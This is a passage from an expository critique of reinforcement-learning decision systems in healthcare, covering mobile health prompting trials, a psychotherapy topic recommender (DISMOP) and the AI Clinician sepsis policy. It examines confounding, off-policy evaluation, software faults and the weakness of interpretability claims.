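The apps use versions of Thompson sampling, a method that bases the chance of taking an action on the estimated probability that it is the best one. In its simplest form, if the algorithm estimates a 70% chance that a prompt will help, it sends the prompt 70% of the time. LinUCB instead always picks the option with the highest score. All three apps also keep the probability of sending a message between 20% and 80%, whatever the algorithm estimates.

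This makes any single decision harder to predict, but it makes the effect of the prompts much easier to measure. Oralytics and MiWaves were micro-randomised trials, in which chance assigns each participant to a prompt or no prompt over and over again, instead of once at the start. Suppose a prompt always adds 10 seconds of brushing, and the algorithm prompts mostly those who have been brushing badly:

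| Recent brushing | Chance of a prompt | With a prompt | Without a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.8 | 80 occasions, 50 seconds | 20 occasions, 40 seconds |
| Good | 0.2 | 20 occasions, 110 seconds | 80 occasions, 100 seconds |

A simple comparison gives an average of 62 seconds with a prompt and 88 without, which wrongly suggests that prompts do harm. This is confounding again, but here the auditor can correct for it because the log contains the probabilities. She weights each occasion by one divided by the probability of what happened on it, so a prompt sent with a 0.2 chance counts five times and one sent with a 0.8 chance counts 1.25 times. This gives the correct averages of 80 seconds with a prompt and 70 without.

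The correction fails if the algorithm always prompts poor brushers, because then there are no unprompted occasions to compare. The limits of 20% and 80% prevent that, but they also disadvantage participants. Even if the algorithm's estimates left no doubt that prompts help Lena, it would still withhold about 28 of her 140. The designers set the limits so that the trial could answer scientific questions, and an honest explanation of why Lena got no prompt on Monday would mention that.

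Like any randomised trial, this measures only an average effect. The main analysis in Oralytics is of brushing after a prompt, rather than the dental disease the programme is meant to prevent.

### Testing whether an app adapted to its users

Random choices can also make an algorithm seem to have learned more than it has. Suppose a HeartSteps user happens to take long walks after his first few suggestions. The algorithm raises its estimate of how much suggestions help him and sends more of them. A graph of its forecasts may then show a steady preference that looks like a finding about him but is due to early chance. *Did we personalize?* sets out a test for this.

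Ghosh and colleagues scored each user by the share of the time that the algorithm forecast a benefit from sending a suggestion. They counted a user as apparently personalised if the score was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. Next, they fitted a model of each user's step counts and set the effect of suggestions to zero, while keeping the user's real circumstances and the unexplained variation in step counts. Finally, they reran the algorithm from the start 500 times per user, with new random draws each time. Suggestions have no effect in these simulated trials, so any apparent personalisation is due to chance.

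The researchers had reliable enough data for 63 of the 91 users, and 18 of the 63 looked personalised. That total was unremarkable, because about 20% of the simulated trials produced a more extreme number. But 17 of the 18 had high scores, more than in any of the 500 simulated trials, and only one had a low score, fewer than in any of them. Low scores are probably common in the simulations because HeartSteps subtracts an allowance for the burden of repeated messages, which pushes the forecast below zero when suggestions have no effect. So the algorithm does seem to have learned that suggestions help some people nearly all the time. When the researchers checked the 18 users individually, they found that luck was an unlikely explanation for 13 and a reasonable one for the other five.

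A high score means that the algorithm expected suggestions to help a user almost regardless of the circumstances. Ghosh and colleagues repeated the test for three items in the state to find out whether the algorithm also adapted to the circumstances.

| Item | Users whose forecasts consistently depended on it | More than luck would produce? |
|---|---|---|
| How variable the user's steps had been at that time of day | 39 of 60 | Yes |
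| Whether the user was at home or work, or elsewhere | 7 of 12 (8 in one passage) | Yes |
| How much the user had used the app | 4 of 43 | No |

The forecasts were mostly higher when the user's steps had been steady and when the user was at home or work. For several users, this gives some support to an explanation like "you get more suggestions at home because they work better for you there". An explanation that cited app use, which the design team had also expected to matter, would probably be based on noise.

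Ghosh and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory. The simulations assume that the algorithm's model of step counts is correct. They also use the corrected data and the algorithm as designed, although the trial departed from both at times. Even a clear pass shows only that the algorithm picked up a real pattern, not that its users walked more than they would have with suggestions at random times. The test also works only on algorithms that choose at random, so it would have to be adapted for LinUCB.

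Trella, Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to Oralytics and tested 16 states. The algorithm had learned that prompts help in the evening when someone has been brushing badly, has had few prompts and did not open the app the day before. It had also learned that prompts don't help in the morning when someone brushes almost perfectly, has had more prompts and did open the app. The forecasts also rose over the trial for poor brushers in the morning who had received more prompts and had not opened the app, but this pattern failed the test because similar rises appeared in simulations where prompts had no effect in that state.

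Suppose the app had told one of those morning brushers, "We sent this because prompts help people in your situation." The explanation would have been faithful, since the app's estimate that prompts help did raise the chance of sending one. But that estimate probably arose by chance, and checking the explanation against the software would not have revealed this.

### Faults during the trials

In both Oralytics and MiWaves, the software sometimes didn't work as intended. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) draw on that experience in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, which advises developers to list possible faults in advance and sort them by severity. Red faults harm participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, and need immediate attention. Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or personalising. Green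 faults only need to be documented, so that analysts can allow for them later. The paper also advises developers to prepare fixed fallback procedures that take over when something breaks.

Both apps had to use their fallbacks. The Oralytics algorithm went down twice, affecting 23 participants the first time and 24 the second, and their phones used the stored schedules until the developers restarted it. Three other times, it could not read its database, and the system decided by coin flip for the seven participants affected. As more people joined the trial, the algorithm began to exceed a limit on requests for app data. It did not learn from the incomplete records, and the developers made the requests more efficient. MiWaves ran out of memory twice, and one crash interrupted a daily update. The algorithm kept the previous day's rule until the next update succeeded.

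Any explanation of a prompt from one of those periods would have to mention the fallback. The prompt was sent on a coin flip, so an explanation program that cited the user's recent brushing would give a false reason.

Early in the Oralytics trial, staff noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled, a problem the automatic checks had missed. The algorithm was working, but another part of the system had timed out before receiving its output and sent out blank schedules. The developers fixed this the next business day.

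One red alarm in MiWaves was meant to go off if a participant received messages at more than 80% or fewer than 20% of decision points in a week. Trella and colleagues report that checks of this kind never found a problem in either trial, which is a little surprising. If each message had depended on a coin flip, about 1.3% of participants would cross one of those limits in any given week by chance, or roughly six cases among 122 people over four weeks. The algorithm may have spread its messages more evenly than a coin would, or the working alarm may have been less strict than the published list describes. An auditor should test such an alarm before treating a lack of alerts as evidence that nothing went wrong.

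On the first day of MiWaves, participant A received the decision meant for participant B. The researchers had removed some participants who turned out to be fraudulent, but nobody had updated the algorithm's list to match. The developers corrected the error within a day. Nothing on A's phone would have looked odd, since a message meant for B looks like any other. An explanation based on A's own check-ins could also have sounded reasonable.

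## A system that suggests topics to psychotherapists

Therapy sessions have no measure as clear as steps or seconds of brushing, crude as those are. *SupervisorBot* (Lin, Cecchi and Bouneffouf, 2022) proposed a program, built on a model called R2D2, that listens to a session and suggests what the therapist should talk about next. *Psychotherapy AI Companion with Reinforcement Learning Recommendations and Interpretable Policy Dynamics* (Lin, Cecchi and Bouneffouf, 2023) trained separate policies for anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal patients, under the name DISMOP (Disorder-Specific Multi-Objective Policies). It also claimed that its pictures of these policies offer interpretable insights, and that claim is the main reason to audit the paper closely.

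The app shows the therapist a running transcript, scores for her relationship with the patient and a ranked list of topics that she can use or ignore. The policy learns to maximise one of those scores, so she sees more of the objective than the REACT therapists did. All the accuracy results come from old transcripts, not from sessions in which a therapist used the app.

### From a patient's words to a reward

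The reward is an estimate of the *working alliance*, meaning the strength of the bond between patient and therapist and the extent of their agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy. Researchers usually measure the alliance with the Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire of 36 statements rated from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Filling it in after every remark would be impractical, so the program estimates the alliance from the words spoken.

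Suppose a patient named Tom tells his therapist, "I don't feel uncomfortable with you any more." The software first identifies who is speaking and turns the speech into text. If the therapist has time to read the transcript while Tom is talking, she can check this step and notice, for example, that the word "don't" is missing.

Next, the program converts the sentence into an *embedding*, a list of 300 numbers that stands for its meaning. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. She can't check this step, because no single number corresponds to anything Tom said.

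Lin, Cecchi and Bouneffouf (2022), in *Deep Annotation of Therapeutic Working Alliance in Psychotherapy*, explain how the embedding becomes a score. The program measures the similarity, s, between Tom's sentence and each statement in the questionnaire. It then adds up the similarities on three scales (bond, task and goal), each with 12 statements:

bond = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + p₁₂s₁₂

Here p is +1 for a favourable statement, such as "I believe _ liked me", and −1 for an unfavourable one, such as "I felt uncomfortable with _". The therapist sees the total but not which statements Tom's sentence resembled.

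The patient's words may well have resembled the wrong statements. *COMPASS* (Lin, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the same method, gives the example of a patient who feels "really understood and supported". Her sentence has a similarity of 0.52 to the statement about feeling uncomfortable and 0.49 to one about agreeing on what to do in therapy. It still got the highest bond score of the three example sentences, as it should. But the similarities seem to depend more on a sentence's topic than on whether it is favourable. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may confuse an irrelevant sentence with an opposite one, although they think their embeddings already capture negation.

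Another problem is that nine of the twelve bond statements count positively and only three negatively. A sentence with a similarity of 0.5 to all twelve therefore scores 9 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 3, so a patient can raise the bond score just by talking in the general style of the questionnaire.

Comparing the scores with patients' own ratings would show how much these problems matter, but *COMPASS* leaves validation by human raters to later work. It instead tests whether the scores help a program guess which of four conditions a patient has, which doesn't show whether the patients trusted their therapists. Adding the scores to patients' words raised accuracy from 44.3% to 46.0%, while adding them to therapists' words, with the same type of model, lowered it from 31.1% to 27.7%.

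Another study, *A natural language processing approach reveals first-person pronoun usage and non-fluency*, did use patients' ratings, which were lower for sessions with more phrases such as "we" and "I think". The questionnaire's statements use "I" heavily, so a reward for resembling them could favour wording associated with a weaker alliance. This is only an inference, since pronouns are a small part of what an embedding captures.

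Even a perfect measure of the alliance would be a proxy for treatment outcome. *COMPASS* cites correlations of 0.19 to 0.32 between the two, so the alliance accounts for about 4% to 10% of the variation in outcomes. A therapist who challenges Tom may weaken the alliance today but help him by next month. DISMOP treats each session as a separate user, so its reward would not include that later benefit.

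### Seven topics

The possible actions come from *Neural Topic Modeling of Psychotherapy Sessions* (Lin, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2022). A program found ten topics in the transcripts, and the researchers named them by reading the turns that scored highest on each. DISMOP can recommend seven of them: self-discovery and reminiscence; play; anger, fear and sadness; counts; ways of dealing with stress; numbers; and continuation.

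It is unclear what a therapist should do with the suggestion "numbers". The suggestion "play" may not refer to play, although it sounds clearer. *COMPASS* lists a similar topic with the example "Play it up", and a ChatGPT summary connects that topic with "playing it by ear". A therapist who sees only the label can't tell whether the program has found a theme or just a word.

One of the three missing topics covers sickness, self-injury and coping. The 2023 paper doesn't explain why it is missing, but Lin and colleagues gave each turn its most likely topic and found seven in use, so presumably this one was never the most likely. As a result, even the policy for suicidal patients can't suggest talking about self-injury. The researchers had only 12 sessions with suicidal patients and reported that the topics fitted them poorly. They also found that suicidal patients' turns with high goal scores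 tended to include words such as "alive" and "stop". Those words may be signs of good therapeutic work or of danger, and the therapist can't tell which from the score.

### How often the policies agreed with therapists

The policy takes in up to ten recent exchanges and produces an embedding, and the program recommends the topic whose average embedding is nearest. Lin and colleagues trained policies with three algorithms (DDPG, TD3 and BCQ), three rewards and five sets of sessions, for 45 combinations in all. They kept 5% of about 220,000 turns for testing. Accuracy is the share of test turns on which the policy picked the topic the therapist had raised.

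| Algorithm and reward | Anxiety | Depression | Schizophrenia | Suicidal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, task | 0.6406 | 0.0002 | 0.1183 | 0.0010 | 0.0232 |
| DDPG, bond | 0.0168 | 0.0001 | 0.0382 | 0.0232 | 0.0001 |
| DDPG, goal | 0.0000 | 0.0010 | 0.0083 | 0.0232 | 0.0011 |
| TD3, task | 0.0232 | 0.0202 | 0.0232 | 0.0051 | 0.0000 |
| TD3, bond | 0.0232 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.3143 | 0.0232 |
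| TD3, goal | 0.0131 | 0.0001 | 0.3144 | 0.3138 | 0.0232 |
| BCQ, task | 0.0001 | 0.0539 | 0.3144 | 0.0232 | 0.0000 |
| BCQ, bond | 0.0232 | 0.0000 | 0.0010 | 0.0000 | 0.0019 |
| BCQ, goal | 0.0232 | 0.0010 | 0.2783 | 0.0000 | 0.6424 |

Picking one of the seven topics at random would score about 0.14, and 38 of the 45 policies scored lower. Lin and colleagues single out the two results near 0.64 and say that the others "provided trivial solutions". They don't compare any policy with a simple baseline, such as always recommending the most common topic.

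The repeated figures suggest that many policies went wrong by settling on one topic and recommending it whatever the patient said. Such a policy would score exactly that topic's share of the test turns. The value 0.0232 appears 11 times, and four values lie between 0.3138 and 0.3144. The three main levels, 0.64, 0.31 and 0.02, add up to about 0.98, as they would if three topics made up nearly all the turns. This is an inference, because the paper does not give the topic frequencies. If it is right, even the two best policies may have learned only which topic is most common.

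The column headings may also be misleading, because all the policies were probably tested on the same mixed set, in which few of the patients were suicidal. If each column had its own test set, one topic would have to make up exactly 2.32% of turns in anxiety, schizophrenia and suicidal sessions alike, which would be a strange coincidence. *COMPASS* gives a maximum of about 400 turns per session, so 5% of the turns from 12 suicidal sessions would be at most about 240. One correct answer would give an accuracy of at least 0.004, yet one policy in the suicidal column scored 0.0010.

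*SupervisorBot*, which evaluated R2D2 earlier, reports correlations between recommended and actual topics for the same 45 combinations. The best combination is the same in both papers for anxiety and depression, but not for suicidal patients or for all sessions together. For suicidal patients, BCQ with the bond reward had the highest correlation (0.4152), but its DISMOP counterpart had an accuracy of 0.0000. The two measures can differ because an embedding can shift in the right direction and still be nearest to the wrong topic. A clinic choosing a policy for suicidal patients would still pick a different one depending on which paper it read.

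Agreement with therapists doesn't measure benefit to patients. A policy with perfect accuracy would reproduce what therapists did in sessions recorded between 1970 and 2012, including their mistakes. A policy that disagreed with them might be better, which is presumably why one would use reinforcement learning rather than imitation. The low scores therefore don't prove that the advice was bad. Judging it would require an estimate of how patients would have fared under it, which the paper doesn't give. *Artificial intelligence (AI) for virtual reality exposure therapy (VRET)*, a review, describes a similar gap. One adaptive system often suggested settings like those that experienced therapists recommend, but its developers could not say whether less experienced therapists would benefit from it.

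### Pictures of a policy

Lin and colleagues present two kinds of visualization as interpretable insights. One plots the average path of a policy's last ten recommendations on a two-dimensional map of the topics. The other is a transition table showing how often the policy moves from each topic to each other topic. They then describe in clinical terms what several policies do, and the table below lists these descriptions alongside each policy's accuracy.

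| Policy | Description | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, task (DDPG) | Goes from anger, fear and sadness back to play | 0.0002 |
| Depression, goal (DDPG) | Stays on anger, fear and sadness | 0.0010 |
| Suicidal, task (DDPG) | Discusses anger, fear and sadness | 0.0010 |
| Suicidal, bond and goal (DDPG) | Keeps returning to ways of dealing with stress | 0.0232 for each |
| Schizophrenia, task (TD3) | Continuously discusses dealing with stress | 0.0232 |
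| Schizophrenia, bond (TD3) | Focuses on "anger and sadness" | 0.0001 |
| Schizophrenia, goal (TD3) | Focuses on self-discovery | 0.3144 |

Seven of these eight policies agreed with therapists less than 3% of the time. Of the two depression policies, one matched the therapist on about 2 turns in 10,000 and the other on about 10. Yet the descriptions sound sensible. A reader could find a clinical reason even for opposite strategies. A therapist might turn to something lighter after a painful subject, or stay with the pain because the patient needs to work through it.

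Policies that favour the same topic also have the same accuracy. All three that favour dealing with stress score 0.0232, and both that stay on anger, fear and sadness score 0.0010. This is what one would expect if each policy recommended a single topic every time. Every row of such a policy's transition table would point to the same topic. It would be true that a stress policy of this kind "keeps returning to ways of dealing with stress", but it would do so regardless of what the patient had said.

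The labels are not reliable either. The paper's methods section defines topic 3 as "counts", but its description of the schizophrenia policy calls the topic "anger and sadness". This is probably a slip, since topic 2 covers those emotions, but the error makes a recommendation to talk about counts sound like good advice for building a bond.

The pictures may accurately record what the policies did, but they don't show why a policy chose a topic, which of Tom's words influenced it, or how much alliance it predicted from the alternatives. The researchers could have tested the clinical readings by retraining the policies with randomly shuffled rewards, much as Ghosh and colleagues reran HeartSteps with the effect of suggestions set to zero. If therapists found equally sensible strategies in the shuffled policies, the readings would be weak evidence about therapy.

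The pictures could at least help developers check the system. If every row of a transition table pointed to the same topic, a developer would have good reason to suspect that training had failed.

Lin and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and warn against over-interpretation. They say the system should not replace human judgement, patients should give informed consent, and the findings need validation on other data. These cautions are sound, but Lin and colleagues also conclude that such models can "provide accurate recommendations", which the accuracy table does not support.

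### Later work

A follow-up, *Conversational Topic Recommendation in Counseling and Psychotherapy with Decision Transformer* (2024), replaced the learning algorithms with a decision transformer, which treats choosing an action as predicting the next item in a sequence. It kept the transcripts and the similarity-based reward, so even a better algorithm would still learn from the same doubtful score. *Automated Working Alliance Assessment in Psychological Counseling Using Gemini and XGBoost* instead predicts one overall alliance score for each session, which is easier to check because people normally fill in the questionnaire about whole sessions, not single remarks.

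There is still little evidence that such tools help therapists. In *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists*, da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) review 73 sources and insist on separating an algorithm's accuracy, trainees' confidence, their performance on practice tasks and their clients' outcomes, because none of these is automatically evidence of another. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) finds that existing reinforcement-learning systems for counselling mostly handle short interactions and struggle with long-term strategy and clinical reward design.

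Some newer systems at least choose among actions that a therapist would recognise. *DeepSAGE* (2026), a counselling program that talks to clients itself, selects from intents such as "clarify", "normalize experience" and "identify feelings". Its reward combines the relevance of the reply with how much the client discloses, and subtracts a penalty that grows with every turn spent in the current stage of therapy. "Identify feelings" is a much better label than "numbers", but a supervisor could not tell from it that the reward also favoured leaving the current stage sooner.

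*MIThinker* (2026) writes out the reasoning behind a counsellor's next move in the terms of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. Its training combines imitation with reinforcement learning, using example thoughts that the researchers reconstructed from real counselling sessions, since transcripts record only what counsellors said. A therapist might find this written reasoning much easier to follow than a transition table, but would still need evidence that it determines the advice.

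## The sepsis dosing policy known as the AI Clinician

Researchers who apply reinforcement learning to medicine often choose sepsis, partly because survival is a clear outcome, treatment involves a long series of decisions, and large collections of intensive-care records are available for research. An influential early policy is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, in *Nature Medicine*. Its developers didn't present it as ready to treat patients. They used data that others could obtain and later released their code, and researchers have since examined the AI Clinician, and policies built like it, in unusual detail.

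Sepsis can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional approach, in which doctors aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give fluids until they stop helping, and then add vasopressors if the patient is still in shock. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital. Doctors still disagree about the balance between the two treatments, and too much of either can do harm.

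### From hospital records to doses

The AI Clinician learned from 80% of 17,083 admissions to intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital. It used offline reinforcement learning, which meant it never tried a dose on a patient. The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's records into four-hour steps, each with 48 variables such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering program then sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar records, each of which became a state.

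Suppose a patient's records at noon are closest to the centre of group 412. For the next four hours, the system recommends the same doses for her as for everyone else in that group. Her earlier history affects the recommendation only if at least one of the 48 variables reflects it.

Each of the 25 actions combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. For both treatments, the first level is no dose, and the other four each cover a quarter of the doses that doctors gave.

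| Level | Fluid over four hours (ml) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | Over 530 | Over 0.45 |

The researchers estimated the effects of treatment by counting how often patients moved from one state to another after each treatment. If 40 patients in state 412 got level 2 of both treatments, and 10 of them were in state 97 four hours later, the estimated chance of that move is 0.25. The researchers ignored moves that occurred fewer than five times, to keep the policy from choosing treatments that doctors had rarely tried.

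The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards and a discount factor of 0.99. An algorithm called policy iteration started with a random policy, calculated the value of each action in each state, switched every state to its best action, and repeated the last two steps until nothing changed. The result is a table with one recommended combination of doses for each of 750 states. Grace's doctor could easily look up row 412, but she would have more trouble finding out what the patients in that state have in common or why the table gives that dose.

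The researchers built 500 such policies from different clusterings and used the other 20% of the Boston records to choose one. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units elsewhere in the United States, where they had to use death in hospital as the outcome. On the scale from −100 to +100, they estimated a value of 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI policy. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor, and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Komorowski and colleagues called the decisions "individualized and clinically interpretable", and Imperial College London publicized the result in a news release titled *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

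The two values are easier to judge as death rates. Without discounting, 84.5 would mean that 7.75% of patients die, and 56.9 that about 21.5% do. But the reward comes at the end of the stay, and discounting shrinks it by about an eighth over 14 steps, roughly the average in the Boston records. With discounting included, the doctors' value corresponds to a death rate of about 17.5%, close to the 16.4% who died in hospital, and the AI policy's value to about 1.7%. This conversion is rough because stays vary in length. Still, it would be very surprising if better doses of two treatments prevented nine in ten deaths, and even the undiscounted figures imply a fall of almost two thirds. The method used to estimate these values therefore needs scrutiny.

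### Estimating survival under a policy that nobody followed

No patient in the records had been treated by the AI Clinician. The researchers therefore used importance sampling, a form of off-policy evaluation that relies on patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formula, which for N patients is:

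V = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) / N

R is a patient's total reward, and w is the weight that the patient carries in the estimate. The weight is a product with one factor for each step of the stay:

w = [πₑ(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × [πₑ(a₂|s₂) / π_b(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here πₑ(a|s) is the probability that the policy under evaluation would choose the action the patient received in that state, and π_b(a|s) is the probability that the doctors would choose it. If the policy always recommends a single action, πₑ is 1 when the doctor chose that action and 0 otherwise. One disagreement during the stay therefore makes the product zero, and the patient contributes nothing to the estimate.

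If doctors agree with the policy half the time at each of ten steps, the chance that a patient's treatment matches it throughout is (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Each step multiplies such a patient's weight by 1 divided by ½, or 2, so the patient ends up with a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and stands in for all the others whose doctors departed from the policy at some point.

In a test set of 3,855 patients, about four would match throughout. If all four survive, the estimate is 4 × 1,024 × 100 / 3,855, or about 106, above the maximum possible value of 100. If one of the four dies, the estimate drops to 53, and if two die, to 0. Komorowski and colleagues used a weighted version that divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within bounds (100, 50 and 0 in the example), but it still depends on four patients.

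They also softened the policy for the evaluation, so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and another action 1% of the time. This gives every patient some weight, but in the example, patients whose treatment matched the recommendations at every step would still carry about 90% of the total weight on average, since 0.99 to the tenth power is 0.904.

The weights also require the probability that doctors would choose each treatment they gave. The phone apps recorded the chance of each prompt, but a hospital record contains only what the doctor did, so researchers have to estimate the probability from the treatment of other patients in the same state. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* gives this as one reason for not using such estimates.

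### Checking how much data supports the estimate

An estimate's effective sample size is the number of patients who actually contribute to it. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers (Komorowski, Celi and Faisal), measured it for a policy of their own, built from the Boston records with 750 states, the same 25 actions and four-hour steps.

Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had nonzero weight. Their average stay was 3.7 steps (about 15 hours), against 13 steps for all patients. The policy and the doctors have fewer chances to disagree during a short stay, so the method favours patients with short stays. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action gave nonzero weight to only 167 patients.

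This is why, with one of the estimators that Gottesman and colleagues tried, the policy that scored highest was never to give either treatment. The only patients who count towards that policy's value are those who received neither, and most of them were not very ill. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling* points out that a policy of withholding treatment only from critical patients would also score well, because doctors nearly always treat such patients and the deaths that follow from withholding treatment get almost no weight.

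A chart in the original *Nature Medicine* paper showed the same warning sign. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the no-treatment policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the estimate for no treatment covers only the healthiest patients, but denied that the same bias explained the AI policy's score. The AI policy gives more vasopressor than doctors do, so it hadn't learned to withhold treatment.

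That reply answers the charge that the AI Clinician simply withholds treatment, but it doesn't make the estimate reliable. Patients whose treatment matched a policy may be healthier than average even if the policy treats many people, and the 25 patients with short stays suggest that this can happen. The developers could have settled the point for their own policy by publishing its effective sample size and the condition of the patients weighted most heavily in the estimate.

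Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had taken the recommended action, and offered this as evidence that the policy avoids rare decisions. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, at most 5% of doctors had taken it. Each time a patient's doctor took the recommended action in one of these states, the patient's weight was multiplied by at least 20, so two such steps in a row multiplied it by at least 400.

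The developers also used their model of how patients move between states to simulate 2.5 million stays. The simulated death rate under the doctors' policy was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This good fit shows that the model can reproduce the results of what doctors did, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the model predicts the results of choices that doctors rarely made.

When scores are noisy, the best-scoring of 500 policies probably owes some of its score to luck. The test on other hospitals guards against luck in the Boston data, but not against bias in the scoring method, which was the same in both places. The developers also held the AI policy fixed and varied the clustering behind the doctors' policy. The AI policy's lower bound was above the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of the versions, and its advantage was less certain in the rest.

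The clustering can also change an individual patient's treatment. Gottesman and colleagues divided the records into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times with different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%. A patient's dose could therefore depend on an arbitrary number unrelated to the patient. An explanation of the final policy would not show this, because it would describe only the clustering that the researchers kept.

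### Why matching doses went with survival

The other evidence for the AI Clinician was that patients did best when their doses matched its recommendations. A graph of mortality against the difference between the actual and recommended doses forms a U with its lowest point near zero. This evidence seems to avoid the difficulties with weights and is much easier to understand.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for their own policy, a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody. All three curves were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. For the no-treatment policy, the difference between the actual and recommended doses is the actual dose. Its curve therefore shows that patients on high doses die more often, because doctors give high doses to the sickest patients. The other two curves look similar because most dose levels are tiny compared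 with the largest doses, so nearly every recommendation is close to zero on the scale of the graph.

In their reply, the developers also noted a limitation of their own graph. It averaged the difference between the given and recommended doses over each patient's stay, so a patient who got a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match. When they redrew the graph using total differences, it looked different.

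### Reading the recommendations

Inspecting a policy's recommendations revealed some faults. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their learned policies tended to give minimal treatment to the most severely ill patients, which a clinician would immediately see makes little sense. Nearly all such patients get aggressive treatment and many die anyway, so the data linked aggressive treatment to poor outcomes and included no comparable untreated patients. The algorithm therefore estimated that minimal treatment, which doctors almost never choose for these patients, might be better.

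In another experiment, the researchers let the algorithm decide only when to put patients on a breathing tube. It did so noticeably more often than doctors. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more help, and a tube was the only help it could offer. When the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the excess disappeared. An explanation for one of the extra intubations could have listed valid signs of serious illness without mentioning that the algorithm had no other treatment to choose.

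Jeter and colleagues looked at individual patients. The original code was not yet available, so they rebuilt the system using one-hour steps and data from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. In the case they present, the policy recommended no treatment for 15 hours, although the patient's blood pressure was below 65 for much of that time.

The developers objected that this was a different model and a single hand-picked patient. They also found it strange that the patient's real doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with hardly any increase in vasopressor. Something outside the record probably explained it. These objections are fair, and the example proves nothing about the AI Clinician itself, but it does show how quickly a doctor can spot a questionable recommendation when it appears beside the patient's blood pressure.

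Jeter and colleagues' explanation was less convincing than their example. They argued that the policy had learned to avoid treating very sick patients because importance sampling ignores cases in which the policy's choice differs from the doctors'. But the AI Clinician's developers used importance sampling to score finished policies, not to train them. When they chose among the 500 policies, the scores could have favoured one that avoided treating these patients, but could not have caused it to learn that behaviour.

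The two groups also disagreed about giving vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Jeter and colleagues said that any doctor would consider this harmful and that the algorithm could learn it by accident because its data were averaged over four-hour steps. If a patient's pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same step, the average can look normal. The algorithm then learns from a record in which a patient with normal pressure received a vasopressor and did well. The developers admitted that four-hour steps are coarse, but they argued that nobody knows the best time to start vasopressors and cited a randomised trial in which earlier treatment had improved the control of shock.

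Reviewing a policy's recommendations therefore works best where doctors already agree, for example that a collapsing patient needs treatment. When a policy recommends a little more vasopressor a little earlier, researchers can't tell from an expert's surprise whether that is a mistake or the improvement they were hoping for.

### The claim that the policy was interpretable

Komorowski and colleagues based this claim on two random forests, which are collections of decision trees. One forest predicted whether doctors had given a drug, and the other predicted whether the AI Clinician recommended it. They then ranked the patient variables by how much they helped each prediction, and sensible clinical measurements ranked highest.

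Jeter and colleagues objected that such a ranking covers all patients at once and doesn't explain any particular dose. In their reply, the developers agreed that it "does not provide interpretability at the level of an individual patient", but defended it as a way to compare the factors that influence doctors' decisions with those that influence the policy's. They rightly rejected another objection, that the two rankings should have been essentially identical. The forests predict different decisions, so their rankings need not match.

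A more basic limitation of the ranking as a safety check is that it doesn't show the direction of an effect. A policy that gave vasopressors whenever blood pressure was low and one that withheld them whenever it was low would both depend heavily on blood pressure. Blood pressure could rank first for both, and a doctor might find either ranking reassuring.

### Reasons for treatment that nobody recorded

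Doctors see things that never enter the 48 variables. One sign of poor circulation is mottled skin. Suppose it isn't recorded, so that patients with and without it end up together in state 412. Doctors notice it and give most of the mottled patients a high dose of vasopressor. In this invented example, the high dose reduces deaths in both groups:

| Skin | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Mottled | 80 patients, 40% die | 20 patients, 50% die |
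| Normal | 20 patients, 5% die | 80 patients, 10% die |
| All patients in state 412 | 100 patients, 33% die | 100 patients, 18% die |

The algorithm is given only the bottom row and learns to recommend the low dose, which is worse for everybody. In the toothbrushing trial, the auditor could correct this kind of confounding because the app had logged the probability of each prompt. Here, in the records, doctors appear to have chosen the high dose half the time, but they actually chose it 80% of the time for mottled patients and 20% for the rest. Importance sampling with a probability of one half leaves the error unchanged.

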